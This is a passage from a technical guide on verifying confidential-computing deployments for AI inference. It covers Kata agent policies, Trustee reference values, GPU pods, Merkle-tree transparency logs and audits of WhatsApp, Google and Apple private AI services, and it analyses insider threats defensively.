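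The host supplies both the file and the hash, so it can choose any initdata it likes. But it cannot hide its choice from a verifier if the guest compares the two and enforces the policy. The verifier needs M to know that the guest does both. Customers of Azure's confidential container groups lack that assurance. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential VMs on public clouds, they can attest the policy for their containers but not Azure's closed-source guest, so they have to trust Microsoft to enforce the policy.

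### A small agent policy

The host controls the pod by sending requests to the kata-agent, and the agent policy determines which requests the agent obeys. The policy is written in Rego, a language for access rules. A short one for the inference server, with an invented image, could look like this:

```
package agent_policy

default CreateSandboxRequest := true
default StartContainerRequest := true
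default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default ReadStreamRequest := false
default SetPolicyRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
    some s in input.storages
    s.source == "registry.example/server@sha256:5ad0…"
}
```

The first two rules let the host set up the pod and start a container that the agent has already created. The last rule permits a new container only if the request names the approved image digest. The agent rejects the other three requests outright, and kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) explains why. ExecProcessRequest would let an administrator run any command inside the pod, ReadStreamRequest would let the host read whatever the server prints, and SetPolicyRequest could let the host loosen the policy and then do either. If the inference server printed each prompt for debugging, ReadStreamRequest alone would be enough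 to expose patient records.

This policy, like the example in the project's documentation that it is based on, is still too loose. It requires one of the container's storage entries to be the approved image but does not restrict the others, so the host could add its own volume. It also does not restrict the container's start command, so the host could launch a shell from the approved image instead of the server. The project's genpolicy tool generates a policy from the pod description, and the project recommends reviewing the result before production use. That review should include the command, environment variables and volumes.

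Even a careful policy has weaknesses. Kulke, who works on Linux at Microsoft's Azure, points out that the policy keeps no state, so it cannot require one container to finish before another starts. It must also keep up with Kata's interface, which changes to serve users who have no interest in confidential computing, and a change could open a new route into the guest. He considers most of the problems manageable but says a policy may not be fully adequate.

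### When somebody changes the image

Suppose an employee of the service wants to replace the reviewed server image A with an altered image B that copies out patient records. If they change only the digest in the pod description, the agent refuses to create the container because the policy doesn't allow B.

The employee therefore edits the policy to allow B, which changes the initdata and its hash. If they leave the old hash in the hardware field, the guest detects the mismatch and stops the pod. If they supply the new hash, the pod starts and B runs, but the report contains the new hash. Trustee can then refuse to release the key, leaving B without usable weights. The employee could also build a guest image that ignores the policy, but that would change M.

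The refusal depends on how the service has configured Trustee. On AMD's and Intel's chips, the initdata hash is in a separate field from the launch measurement, M. Editing the initdata therefore leaves M unchanged, and a policy has to check the separate field explicitly. kvant, a cloud provider that tested the software with IBM, instead describes the hash as part of the launch measurement, in which case an edit would automatically break the match with the reference values.

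Confidential Containers' *Policies* recommends a basic policy that releases a secret if the token's overall verdict is "affirming". One of the claims behind that verdict concerns executables, and its best value means that the machine loaded only approved programs during boot. Containers start after boot, so the policy could still release the key to image B. To prevent this, the key's owner has to add a condition on the initdata, either in the policy that produces the verdict or in the one that releases the key. Trustee supports conditions on both the initdata's hash and its individual fields.

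### Signed images and runtime measurement

A service that releases a new image every week can avoid changing its initdata each time by having the guest accept any image signed with a particular key. The guest checks the signature when it downloads the image, so an attacker who controls the registry cannot substitute an unsigned one.

kvant writes that the signature check guarantees "it's the right workload". For the hospital this is too strong. The signature proves only that someone with the signing key approved the image, and in our example that someone works for the service. The key would also accept last year's release with a known flaw. A digest in the agent policy avoids both problems, at the cost of a new initdata hash with every release.

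In the project's instructions, the signature policy and the public key are files in Trustee, and the policy refers to the key by its path. Whoever administers Trustee could replace the key without changing M or the initdata. An outside client should therefore insist on digests, or at least on a public key written into the initdata.

Runtime measurement records events but does not prevent them. A program in the pod can use the attestation agent to log an event, and on Intel's TDX the agent normally extends runtime register RTMR3 with the event's hash. Trustee then checks the log against the register. This suits an inference server that runs for weeks, because the server can record a change of model made after the launch measurement. But AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers of its own, and a malicious program could log a false event.

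Kulke considered logging every request to the kata-agent so that a verifier could replay the log. The verifier would then have to judge many harmless but unpredictable entries, such as addresses the cluster assigns. The project chose policies instead, which let the guest accept expected variations and reject any other request before carrying it out.

### How reference values get into Trustee

Trustee's checks on M are only as reliable as its reference values. The reference value provider service accepts a message containing evidence about software, and a component called an extractor turns that message into reference values. Confidential Containers' *Reference Value Provider Service* describes three extractors. Confidential Containers' *Reference Values* shows that an administrator can also set the values in a configuration file when using the Trustee operator, which manages Trustee on Kubernetes.

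| Route | What it accepts | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Sample extractor | A plain list of names and values | None, and the extractor is always enabled |
| SWID extractor | Manufacturers' manifests, so far tested with Nvidia's for GPU firmware | None; somebody has to verify the manifest beforehand |
| In-toto extractor | In-toto provenance metadata | Verifies the metadata, but only if the builder of Trustee switched this feature on |
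| Configuration file | Values typed or pasted by an administrator | None in the documented example |

The project states that the service generally expects signed messages and that unsigned ones are for testing. However, operators cannot exclude the sample extractor through configuration, and the documented command for registering a value includes no password or key. Anyone who can reach the service over the network may therefore be able to add the measurement of a malicious guest. By default, the service listens only on the local machine, but the instructions for running it in a container make it listen on all network addresses. Trustee operators should restrict network access to the service.

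Trustee checks provenance itself only through the in-toto extractor. Even then, D still has to be linked to M, because provenance normally lists only file digests. The build can provide this link by calculating M from its own output and including it in the signed metadata. Otherwise, a separate program has to verify the provenance, calculate M, and register the result.

For most services, the separate program is probably more practical. It can use the ordinary tools for SLSA provenance and measurement prediction, then register M through the sample extractor. This is safe if no other program can register values and reviewers can repeat the calculation. Trustee's database would contain an unsigned number, but the service could show where the number came from.

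### The provenance of the project's own software

The guest image contains the project's code, so its origin matters as much as that of the inference server. In February 2025, Confidential Containers reported that it had reached SLSA Build Level 2, which requires provenance signed by a hosted platform. The report covered the components unevenly:

| Component | Role | Provenance in February 2025 |
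|---|---|---|
| kata-containers | The runtime and the kata-agent | Yes |
| guest-components | The attestation programs in the guest | Yes |
| cloud-api-adaptor | Starts pods as separate cloud VMs | Yes, for the VM image |
| enclave-cc | Runs containers in Intel SGX enclaves | To be done |
| Confidential Containers operator | Installs the software on a cluster | To be done |
| trustee | Checks evidence and releases keys | To be done |
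| trustee-operator | Installs Trustee | To be done |

The project started with the software inside the guest, sensibly, because that software handles the data. But Trustee holds the keys, and an altered Trustee could release them to anyone. The project does not appear to have published a newer table. A February 2026 edit to the post fixed its formatting but did not change the list, so it is little evidence of what the developers have done since.

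A service can check the current state for the exact files it uses. GitHub's command-line tool looks up provenance by digest, and the project has a script that also requires the right repository and commit. The project's dependency list uses tags, which are labels that their owner can move to another file, so the script first resolves each tag to a digest and then verifies the provenance for that digest. The published example does this only if the builder sets an option, so anyone rebuilding the guest image should make sure it is on.

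### Pods with GPUs

Nvidia adapted this software for GPU servers and released the first production version of its design in May 2026. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* lists the parts: Kata Containers 3.29, a stripped-down guest image protected by dm-verity, and the KBS protocol for requesting keys. The Nvidia driver runs inside the confidential VM, and the host has none. A program in the VM prepares the GPU early in the boot, before the kata-agent starts any containers.

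The first version supports the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.0 added the HGX B300 platform and Kata Containers 3.31.0. Every GPU on a machine must be in confidential mode, and a pod cannot use only part of a GPU, so even a small model takes up a whole one. Red Hat now also offers such GPU pods for production use on customers' own hardware.

Tinfoil's boot code checks the GPUs, and the client infers the result from M. In Nvidia's design, Trustee does this check. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* calls for a key-release policy that requires good results for both the CPU and the GPU, with the GPU's firmware compared against Nvidia's manifests. The "affirming" policy in the project's own documentation checks only the CPU's result. A service that copies that policy could release the weights to a pod whose GPU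 has failed the check.

The template also requires the operator to register the guest image's SHA-256 digest as a reference value before releasing production keys. Taken literally, this uses D where M is needed. The operator should register the measurements calculated from the image and keep the digest as a record of which image they reviewed. The template separately mentions loading CPU measurements, so Nvidia may intend the operator to do this.

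Nvidia leaves production attestation to the upstream project. Nvidia's *Attestation* provides only a test setup in which a client without confidential hardware asks Trustee for a secret. Nvidia counts a refusal as success because it proves that the parts can communicate. A Trustee that has no reference values and gives its keys to every genuine confidential VM would also refuse this client.

### Evidence for the hospital

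Trustee checks, for a key's owner, whether a pod is fit to receive the key. In our example the owner is the service, which wants to keep its weights from the cloud company. The hospital learns nothing from a successful key release, because the service's staff choose the reference values and policies. They can approve image B whenever they want, and they could also give the key to a server outside any confidential VM.

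kvant runs Trustee in a confidential environment on an IBM mainframe so that cluster administrators cannot tamper with it. This would help the hospital only if the hospital could also verify which policies that copy of Trustee enforces and who may change them.

The hospital could use a Trustee run by somebody it trusts, such as an auditor. Red Hat describes a passport model, in which one Trustee checks the pod and issues a token that a separate party accepts. The pod could show the auditor's token to the hospital's client in the same way. The hospital would then depend on the auditor to keep the Trustee's reference values current.

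Alternatively, the client can check the evidence directly. The project has an interface that lets a container request an attestation report and choose its report data, such as the hash of a session key. The interface must be enabled in the kernel command line, which M covers. The hospital's client then needs two expected values, M for the guest image and a hash h for the initdata. Reviewers can establish h in advance by reading the agent policy and matching each image digest in it to provenance or a rebuild. They should check every container in the pod, because any of them may be able to request a report for its own key.

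A service with many kinds of pods would have to publish many such hashes. Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems, reduces the client's work by adding a coordinator. The service gives the coordinator a manifest listing the permitted initdata documents. Each pod sends its report to the coordinator and receives a certificate only if its initdata hash is on the list. The client can verify the coordinator and the manifest, then rely on the certificates for the other pods. The client still has to compare the manifest with a reviewed version, since the service wrote it.

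Comparing hashes does not show the client what a policy permits. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *TrustMee* that Trustee exposes the agent policy only as a digest. They built an add-on that verifies the hardware evidence, then lists the permitted images, commands and debug settings in the result. A client could use this to accept any policy that allows only reviewed images and no debugging, without needing a new reference value each time the policy's layout changes. The client would have to trust the add-on to interpret the policy correctly, and misinterpretation is a real risk for handwritten policies because Rego is so flexible.

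Giving each pod its own VM also adds overhead, and two designs let pods share one. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) puts a hash of the pod's description in the report data of a shared TDX machine. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) can attest either each pod or the whole machine. When it attests the whole machine, a program on that machine rejects any container image whose digest is not on a signed list. Clients verify the cluster's entry point against a signed manifest before they trust the connection.

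Both designs rely on the software in the shared VM to identify the pod correctly and isolate it from other pods. Ordinary containers share a kernel, so a kernel flaw could let one pod read another's data even though the report is correct. For patient records, a separate VM for each pod seems worth the extra memory and startup time, unless the service itself runs all the pods in the shared VM and the hospital's reviewers have approved every one.

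### Mistakes that leave the chain open

The simplest mistake is to name a container image by its tag, such as "latest" or "v2". The owner of the registry can move the tag to another image without changing the pod description or the initdata. Provenance doesn't help because it applies to a digest, not a tag. According to Nvidia, even Trustee's own installation file for version 0.21.0 downloads whichever images are currently tagged "latest", which do not match that version. Nvidia lists the digests to use instead.

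Permissive defaults are more dangerous because everything appears to work. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns against using the default agent policy in production and calls for disabling at least ExecProcessRequest. Putting a policy in the initdata isn't enough if that policy is just as permissive. The project's image proxy setup instructions include a sample policy that allows every request, including requests to run commands and replace the policy. A service that copied the sample to get its proxy working would leave the pod open to its administrators, even though the initdata hash would be valid.

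Trustee's default key-release policy is also permissive. It accepts any evidence that does not come from the built-in test program, so a requester must have used real confidential hardware but may have run anything on it. The project's example Kubernetes configuration contains an empty list of reference values. If the operator leaves it empty, the attestation service should return a poor verdict, but the default policy ignores the verdict and releases the key, which hides the fact that the values are missing.

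An honest pod passes its test with or without these mistakes. Nvidia's template therefore includes tests that must fail: a modified guest image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired certificates or manifests, the wrong runtime, and an attempt to run a command in the pod. The service should add two more: a container image with an unapproved digest, and an initdata file whose policy has been changed to allow that image. In the second test, the pod may start, but Trustee must refuse to release the key and the hospital's client must refuse to connect.

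## Publishing the expected measurements in a public log

The hospital's client needs the expected measurements whether the server boots from a finished image or downloads containers later. The simplest way to provide them is for the service to sign a list and post it on its website. The signature proves that the list came from the service, but not that other customers received the same one.

The service could therefore build an altered image for the hospital and sign its measurement for the hospital alone. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn about this kind of image, altered for one victim. If the client also requires signatures from outside rebuilders, the service has to corrupt the rebuilders too, but a court order could compel them to sign in secret.

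If the client accepts M only with proof that a transparency log contains it, the service must publish the altered image's measurement before using the image. Anyone who reads the log can then find a measurement that matches no known release.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Most logs use a Merkle tree, which lets the operator prove with a few hashes that an entry is present. The client then doesn't need to download and search the whole log, which would be slow for a log with a million entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for logging website certificates, and logs for software use much the same design.

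Take a log with eight entries, e1 to e8. The operator hashes each entry with a zero byte in front, then hashes the results in pairs with a byte of value one in front:

- h1 = H(0 || e1), and so on up to h8
- h12 = H(1 || h1 || h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
- h1234 = H(1 || h12 || h34), and likewise h5678
- R8 = H(1 || h1234 || h5678)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The root, R8, depends on all the entries and their order. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to produce the log's signed tree head.

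Say the sixth entry contains the hospital's M. The operator's inclusion proof consists of h5, h78 and h1234, and the client uses it as follows:

1. Hash the entry to get h6.
2. Combine h5 and h6 into h56.
3. Combine h56 and h78 into h5678.
4. Combine h1234 and h5678, and compare the result with R8 in the signed tree head.

To produce a valid proof that the log contains an entry when it does not, the operator would have to find different inputs with the same hash.

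At 32 bytes per hash, this proof takes 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log with a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The server can send the proof along with its attestation report, so the client doesn't have to contact the log when it connects.

Certificate logs can also sign a promise to add an entry soon, so that a website doesn't have to wait for the entry to be added. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an earlier draft of the same standard, anyone holding such a promise can later demand the inclusion proof, and a log that cannot supply it has misbehaved. An inference service that releases an image once a week can wait for the inclusion proof instead of relying on a promise.

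### Proving that old entries have not changed

An inclusion proof applies to one version of the log. The operator could later remove an entry, build a new tree and sign its root. Auditors detect this with a consistency proof, which shows that the current log begins with all the entries of an earlier version.

Suppose an auditor saved the tree head when the log had six entries. Its root was R6 = H(1 || h1234 || h56). The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines h1234 with h56 and checks that the result is the saved R6. They then combine h56 with h78, combine h1234 with that result, and check that they get R8. Both roots are computed from the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had replaced e3, h1234 would be different and would no longer produce R6.

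### When the operator shows people different logs

A log operator who cooperates with the service can get around both proofs by keeping two versions of the log, an attack called a split view. The first five entries are the same in both, but the sixth records the altered image in the hospital's version and a harmless release in everyone else's. Each version has its own signed tree heads and valid proofs, so neither the hospital nor the auditors notice anything wrong.

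The operator must then keep showing the hospital a separate copy of the log permanently, because no consistency proof can connect the two copies. If the hospital ever compares a tree head with somebody else's, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated, but clients rarely make this comparison.

Witnesses can do the comparison for them. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. An honest witness therefore never signs both copies of a split log.

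The client can require signatures from k of n witnesses. Any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members, and the operator can get enough signatures for both copies only if every shared member is dishonest. If the client requires three of five, one dishonest witness can be enough. If it requires four of five, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but two witnesses going offline would hold up every new release.

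A service can also submit its entries to a log that another company runs. A split view then requires both companies to cooperate, which is an improvement over a log the service runs itself. But one court order could cover both companies, so witnesses are still useful.

### Somebody has to read the log

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software. The altered image gets an inclusion proof as valid as the reviewed image's, and the hospital's client will connect to it. The patient records may have leaked by the time somebody finds the entry. The log can only expose the service afterwards, though the risk of exposure may deter its operator.

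The size of the risk depends on monitors, which are programs that download and examine every new entry. A monitor for the inference service would fetch the image, compute M, compare it with the entry, and check that reviewers have approved the source commit. The service should run a monitor too, because an entry the service did not make would mean somebody had stolen its signing key.

The hospital can give monitors time to check new entries by having its client accept only entries that are at least a day old. A monitor could then issue a warning before any records reached the altered image, provided the client could receive it. Urgent security fixes would also arrive a day late, but the delay seems worthwhile for summarising patient records, which can usually wait.

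### What an entry should contain

Monitors can do this work only if the entry leads them to the software. For the inference server, a useful entry would contain the following:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Service, component, and whether it is for production or testing | Keeps a test image from standing in for the production server |
| Launch measurement for each supported hardware configuration, with the required launch policy | The client compares these with the attestation report |
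| Initdata hash, for servers that load containers after boot | Covers the container policy, which M may leave out |
| Image digest D | Identifies the exact file to inspect |
| Source commit S | Tells reviewers which code to read |
| Provenance, or its digest and location | Connects S to D |
| Location of the image, firmware and build instructions | Lets monitors recompute M and rebuild the image |
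| Root hash of the model weights | Shows when the service changes the model |
| Release number and expiry date | Lets clients refuse old releases with known flaws |

The service with three machine sizes, two processor models and two host kernels had twelve launch measurements. Each is 48 bytes on AMD's chips, so all twelve take 576 bytes and fit easily in one log entry. Keeping them together also helps monitors, who can derive all twelve from the same files and treat a thirteenth as suspicious.

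If a log entry contains only hashes, monitors can count releases but can't judge them. The service therefore has to keep the hashed files available for as long as anyone might want to investigate, and monitors should save their own copies in case it doesn't. If the source is private, the entry can still contain its hash and the certificates from an attested build and audit.

### Choosing between Rekor and SCITT

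A service can use Rekor, the public log run by Sigstore, instead of building its own. Anyone can submit a file's digest to Rekor, with a signature and the key or certificate needed to check it. Rekor verifies the signature, adds an entry to its Merkle tree and returns a proof. It does not store the file, so the service must host the image elsewhere. Tinfoil uses Sigstore to publish the measurements of its releases.

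SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force that different operators can implement. Delignat-Lavaud and Fournet, who helped write it, proposed a similar system in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*. An issuer signs a statement about a product and submits it to a transparency service, which uses a registration policy to decide whether to accept it. The service logs each accepted statement and returns a receipt, which is signed proof of the log entry. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and a client can check both offline.

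| | Rekor | SCITT |
|---|---|---|
| What is available | A running public log and the software behind it | A specification for operators to implement |
| Who can add entries | Anyone with a valid signature | Issuers whose statements satisfy the operator's policy |
| What the client checks | The signature, the signer's identity and the inclusion proof | The issuer's signature and the receipt |
| Main difficulty for the hospital | Monitors must pick out the service's entries among everyone else's | Somebody must run the log and set a sensible policy |

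A SCITT operator could refuse to register a measurement unless two rebuilders had signed it. If the operator applied this policy honestly, it would prevent some malicious releases as well as expose them. For a single inference service, Rekor is easier because it already exists and GitHub records its provenance for public repositories in a Sigstore log. SCITT might suit a group of hospitals that wanted a log with its own admission rules.

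### WhatsApp's log at Cloudflare

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages inside confidential VMs, so that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, cannot read them. It uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), when Meta releases a new component, it archives the file, submits the file's digest to a log that Cloudflare runs, and receives Cloudflare's signature.

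WhatsApp's client uses the signed digest as its reference value. It rejects a server if the signature has expired, the digest is on a revocation list, or the entry belongs to the wrong namespace. Each of the twelve namespaces covers one kind of component, such as VM images, containers, language models or system prompts. Meta also logs the certificates of the processors it uses, so outsiders can check whether any of those chips has a publicly known compromise.

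Meta promises to give the binaries to "eligible researchers", not to all outsiders, so that they can inspect and run them. It keeps the models and system prompts private and logs only their digests. If an image contains a security fix that is still under embargo, Meta may delay releasing that image to researchers, typically by up to 90 days. WhatsApp's client stops accepting a VM image after about three weeks, so a delayed image could serve users for the whole time it is accepted before any outside researcher saw it.

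Meta states in a footnote that the log does not use a Merkle tree. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, explain what this means for a split view. Cloudflare signs a series of numbered records, called epochs, but nothing connects one epoch to the next. It could therefore give two researchers different digests for the same epoch, and they would have to compare every epoch to find the mismatch. The auditors, from Trail of Bits, suggested including the digest of each epoch in the next:

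D_(X+1) = SHA-256(D_X, T_(X+1))

where D_X is the log's digest at epoch X and T_(X+1) is the new entry. Two researchers with the same latest digest would then know that their entire histories matched. For the longer term, they recommended a Merkle tree and suggested looking at Sigstore and Rekor.

The auditors rated the problem as informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside their remit. Meta replied that future versions would allow cryptographic verification, but 20 months after the February 2025 review, its own document still describes a simple log. This seems a serious weakness if the aim is to protect users from Meta itself. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a separate audit by the security company NCC Group, that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users. They conclude that the protection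 ultimately depends on the damage to Cloudflare's reputation if someone discovered its complicity.

The Trail of Bits team also found several ways to misuse the log or avoid it without Cloudflare's help:

| Flaw | What a dishonest Meta engineer could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The client did not check the namespace | Register a malicious image in an unmonitored test log | Fixed |
| Entries did not expire | Run an old image with a known flaw | Fixed |
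| The server started even if its check of the models and prompts failed | Load files that were not in the log | Fixed |
| Digests of private folders did not cover the file names | Rename files so that the server used them for another purpose | Not fixed |
| The VM loaded settings that M did not cover | Make a correctly logged image run malicious code at startup | Fixed |

The file-name flaw is easy to reproduce. Meta hashed each file in a folder, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the result. Suppose a folder contains one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. An engineer could rename the files so that the server ignored the first prompt and used the second for long conversations. The digest would not change as long as the files stayed in the same order. Meta answered that private files contain no executable code and that its internal controls limit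 the risk. Packing the folder into an archive before hashing it would fix the problem, and the service in our example should do this with its weights and configuration.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully resolved 16 of 28 issues and partly resolved four before launch, leaving eight of low or informational severity unresolved. One of the partly resolved issues was that outsiders could not rebuild the VM images. Hess and colleagues describe an engineer who alters the firmware to compare only the first four of the 32 bytes in each boot file's hash. The altered firmware changes M, but the engineer includes it in a routine release, so Meta logs the new value as usual. The engineer then needs only about 2^32, or 4.3 billion, attempts to make a malicious initial filesystem that passes the check, which is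 feasible on ordinary computers.

The log would accurately record that firmware, but a reviewer would have to notice a tiny change in a compiled file. Meta has since automated its builds, added provenance checks and published more source code. The images were still not fully reproducible when the auditors finished. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that full transparency would require open source and reproducible builds for every component.

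### Google's ledger for Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models in the cloud for features on users' phones. Its front-end servers use AMD's confidential VMs, while the models run on Google's own AI chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google publishes the digests of its server programs in a ledger before they handle any traffic. For the first release, it published the digests but not the programs, which it made available to outside auditors.

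A phone can connect without a proof from this ledger. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, NCC Group's audit of the system (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the phone trusts a server that can use a particular secret key. Google's internal systems check a server's attestation against Google's own reference values before letting it use that key. An outsider can therefore read the published digests but cannot confirm that the server answering a phone runs one of the programs they identify. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases.

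The auditors also reviewed the procedure for tracing a program through the log and found that only Google, and auditors it had given internal access, could verify the programs. The instructions did not explain how to recognise the genuine signing keys, so an auditor following them would also have accepted entries signed with an attacker's key. The procedure also used Rekor, but the demonstration did not check that the entries were in it. It was also unclear whether the log covered configuration files that could affect security.

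A command-line tool in the procedure repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker who controlled its input could make it display a false success message. Google told the auditors that it had fixed this. The procedure was still under development, so later versions may have fixed the other problems too.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against malicious insiders, but that Google itself could still expose their data, which they consider unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process it. Even so, Google would find it harder to change the server software in secret if phones required proof that the software was in the log and outsiders could inspect the programs. A log without those checks offers little protection to a hospital that distrusts the service as well as its employees.

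## Publishing every production image: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs the Apple Intelligence models that are too large for a phone or laptop. Unlike Google's phones, Apple's devices require proof that a server's software is in a public log. Apple also publishes that software so that outsiders can examine it.

The hospital could not run its own summarising service on PCC, because Apple gives outside developers no interface to it. But its staff may already be sending patient data there. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the PCC software on Apple's devices and found that the built-in tools use PCC to summarise a text or an email. The device decides to use PCC without telling the user, and no setting restricts it to local models. A doctor who summarises a referral letter with these tools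 therefore depends on Apple's chain of evidence.

### Whole servers instead of confidential VMs

Apple builds the original PCC nodes around its own chips. Each chip contains a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds private keys and never releases them to the main processor. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, the nodes also run an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS, and they use the iPhone's Secure Boot, which starts only software that Apple has signed.

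PCC software runs on the entire server, so it doesn't sit on top of an untrusted hypervisor the way a confidential VM does. Apple measures all the code on the machine and leaves out the tools an administrator could use to look inside, such as a remote shell, a debugger and general-purpose logging. Only predefined kinds of log entries and metrics can leave the node. Reviewers have more to inspect than they would with a small guest image, but they don't have to deal with a cloud provider adding its own unpublished firmware.

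The node deletes the letter after returning the summary. The Secure Enclave also generates new random encryption keys for the data volume at every restart, so nobody can read what the node wrote there before. Dittmar and colleagues point out that cryptography alone cannot make a node delete a request. The doctor's privacy therefore depends on what the node's software does.

### From a signed manifest to a log entry

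Apple's boot files come with a signed manifest, a list of the boot components in a format called Image4. Much of the operating system and the services arrives in cryptexes, which are sealed packages of code and data that the node mounts as it boots. A further signed list, the trust cache, identifies the programs that may run. A release goes through the following steps:

1. Apple builds the software and signs the manifest and the trust caches.
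2. Apple approves them for each individual node.
3. Apple adds the release's measurements to an append-only public log.
4. The node boots. Its Secure Enclave loads the trust caches, and nobody can change them until the next boot.
5. Apple publishes the software image, at the latest 90 days after the log entry.

Because Apple approves the software node by node, each machine has its own version of the manifest, called a boot ticket. Apple's PCC security guide has an appendix on "canonicalization", the procedure for constructing a release from a ticket, according to the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. The procedure presumably removes the values that differ between machines, so that thousands of nodes with the same software can share one log entry. By comparison, the inference service in our example needed twelve reference values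 for one release.

The trust cache solves the problem that containers pose for a confidential VM, because a program that arrives after boot cannot run unless a signed list already includes it. Apple states that the attestation covers all code on the node, but the guide's contents list also has a chapter on properties that operators can configure, and assets that Apple can distribute, while a node is running. A reviewer therefore has to find out what those properties and assets can change, as well as what the programs do.

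### What the doctor's device checks

Apple wants to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised node, so the device has to show that it may use PCC without revealing whose it is. It does this with blind signatures, which allow a server to sign a token without seeing it. Jonathan Mortensen, whose company builds a similar service, compares them to arcade coins in Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*: the machine accepts a valid coin without knowing who bought it. A request then works like this:

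1. In advance, the device obtains a long-lived credential from Apple and uses it to get a batch of one-time tokens.
2. When the doctor asks for a summary, the device contacts PCC through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's network address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer offers a small set of nodes that are probably free. It does not know who is asking.
4. The device receives an attestation bundle for each node, with the certificate for the node's keys and the measurements of its software.
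5. The device checks the certificate and looks for a release in the public log that matches the measurements.
6. The device encrypts the letter with a key for this request, then wraps that key, meaning that it encrypts the key separately for each node that passed.
7. One of those nodes unwraps the key, reads the letter and returns the summary.

If a node's measurements match no logged release, the device does not wrap the key for it, so the node cannot read the encrypted letter even if it receives it. An attacker in the middle cannot read it either, because the node's private key cannot leave its Secure Enclave. A confidential VM guards against the same attacker by including a hash of the session key in the report data.

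Some requests need more than one node. The guide has a chapter on "transitive trust". This means that a node validates other nodes' attestations on behalf of the device. Reviewers therefore have to confirm that the validating node's software checks the others as strictly as the device would.

The limited set of nodes in step 3 reduces the damage from a physical attack. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a single node, which could then decrypt only a small share of all requests. According to Apple, the attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to direct the hospital's requests to that node by network address.

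### Inspectable binaries and some of the source

| What Apple publishes | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Measurements of every production release | Recognise a release and notice a new one |
| The software image of every production release | Inspect the programs and compare them with the measurements |
| sepOS (the Secure Enclave's operating system) and iBoot (the bootloader), both unencrypted | Examine the two programs on which the other checks depend |
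| Research tools | Run a release on a Mac and debug it |
| Source code for selected components | Read how those components are meant to work |

Apple had not included sepOS and iBoot in plaintext on any earlier platform. This matters because a flaw in either program could undermine the measurements of everything loaded later.

Apple releases the source code under a licence that limits its use. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, lists four of the projects. CloudAttestation creates and validates a node's attestation, and Thimble includes the program on the user's device that enforces the check against the log. splunkloggingd filters the log entries that leave a node, and srd_tools contains the research tools. The selection is sensible because a mistake in any of the first three could expose a request or let the wrong server receive it.

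In the notation M = μ(β(S)), Apple publishes the finished artifact β(S), and outsiders can measure it. They cannot repeat the build β because they lack most of the source S, and Dittmar and colleagues found that even the published parts have no reproducible build. The compiled programs also lack symbols, the function and variable names that make machine code easier to follow. Outsiders can therefore trace a live node to a binary they can inspect, but they have to trust Apple that the source matches that binary.

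Inspecting binaries, unlike reading source, lets a reviewer examine the code that actually runs, including anything a compromised compiler inserted. But it takes much longer, and an operating system contains a great deal of machine code. A deliberate weakness of a few instructions would be easier to overlook there than in readable source with a public history of changes.

### Up to 90 days without an image

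Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The wording suggests that Apple wants time to fix a flaw in its other products before the PCC image reveals it.

Apple calls this promise an enforceable guarantee because devices send data only to nodes that run "publicly listed software". However, devices require a log entry, which a release has from the first day, and nothing in Apple's account indicates that they also wait for the image to be published.

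Suppose Apple logs a release on 1 March and starts using it the same day. Researchers can see its measurements immediately but may have to wait until 30 May for the programs. If Apple replaces it in April, the release could process all its requests before anyone outside Apple has inspected it, so a release that copied out referral letters could do so for weeks.

Apple could not hide the evidence by publishing a cleaned-up image, because that image's hash would not match the log. If it published nothing, the log would still contain an entry with no matching image. As with WhatsApp's log, this deters a malicious release but does not prevent one. The hospital could configure its own client to accept only releases whose images reviewers had already examined, but a doctor with an iPhone depends on Apple's rule for which releases to accept.

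### Inspecting a release on a Mac

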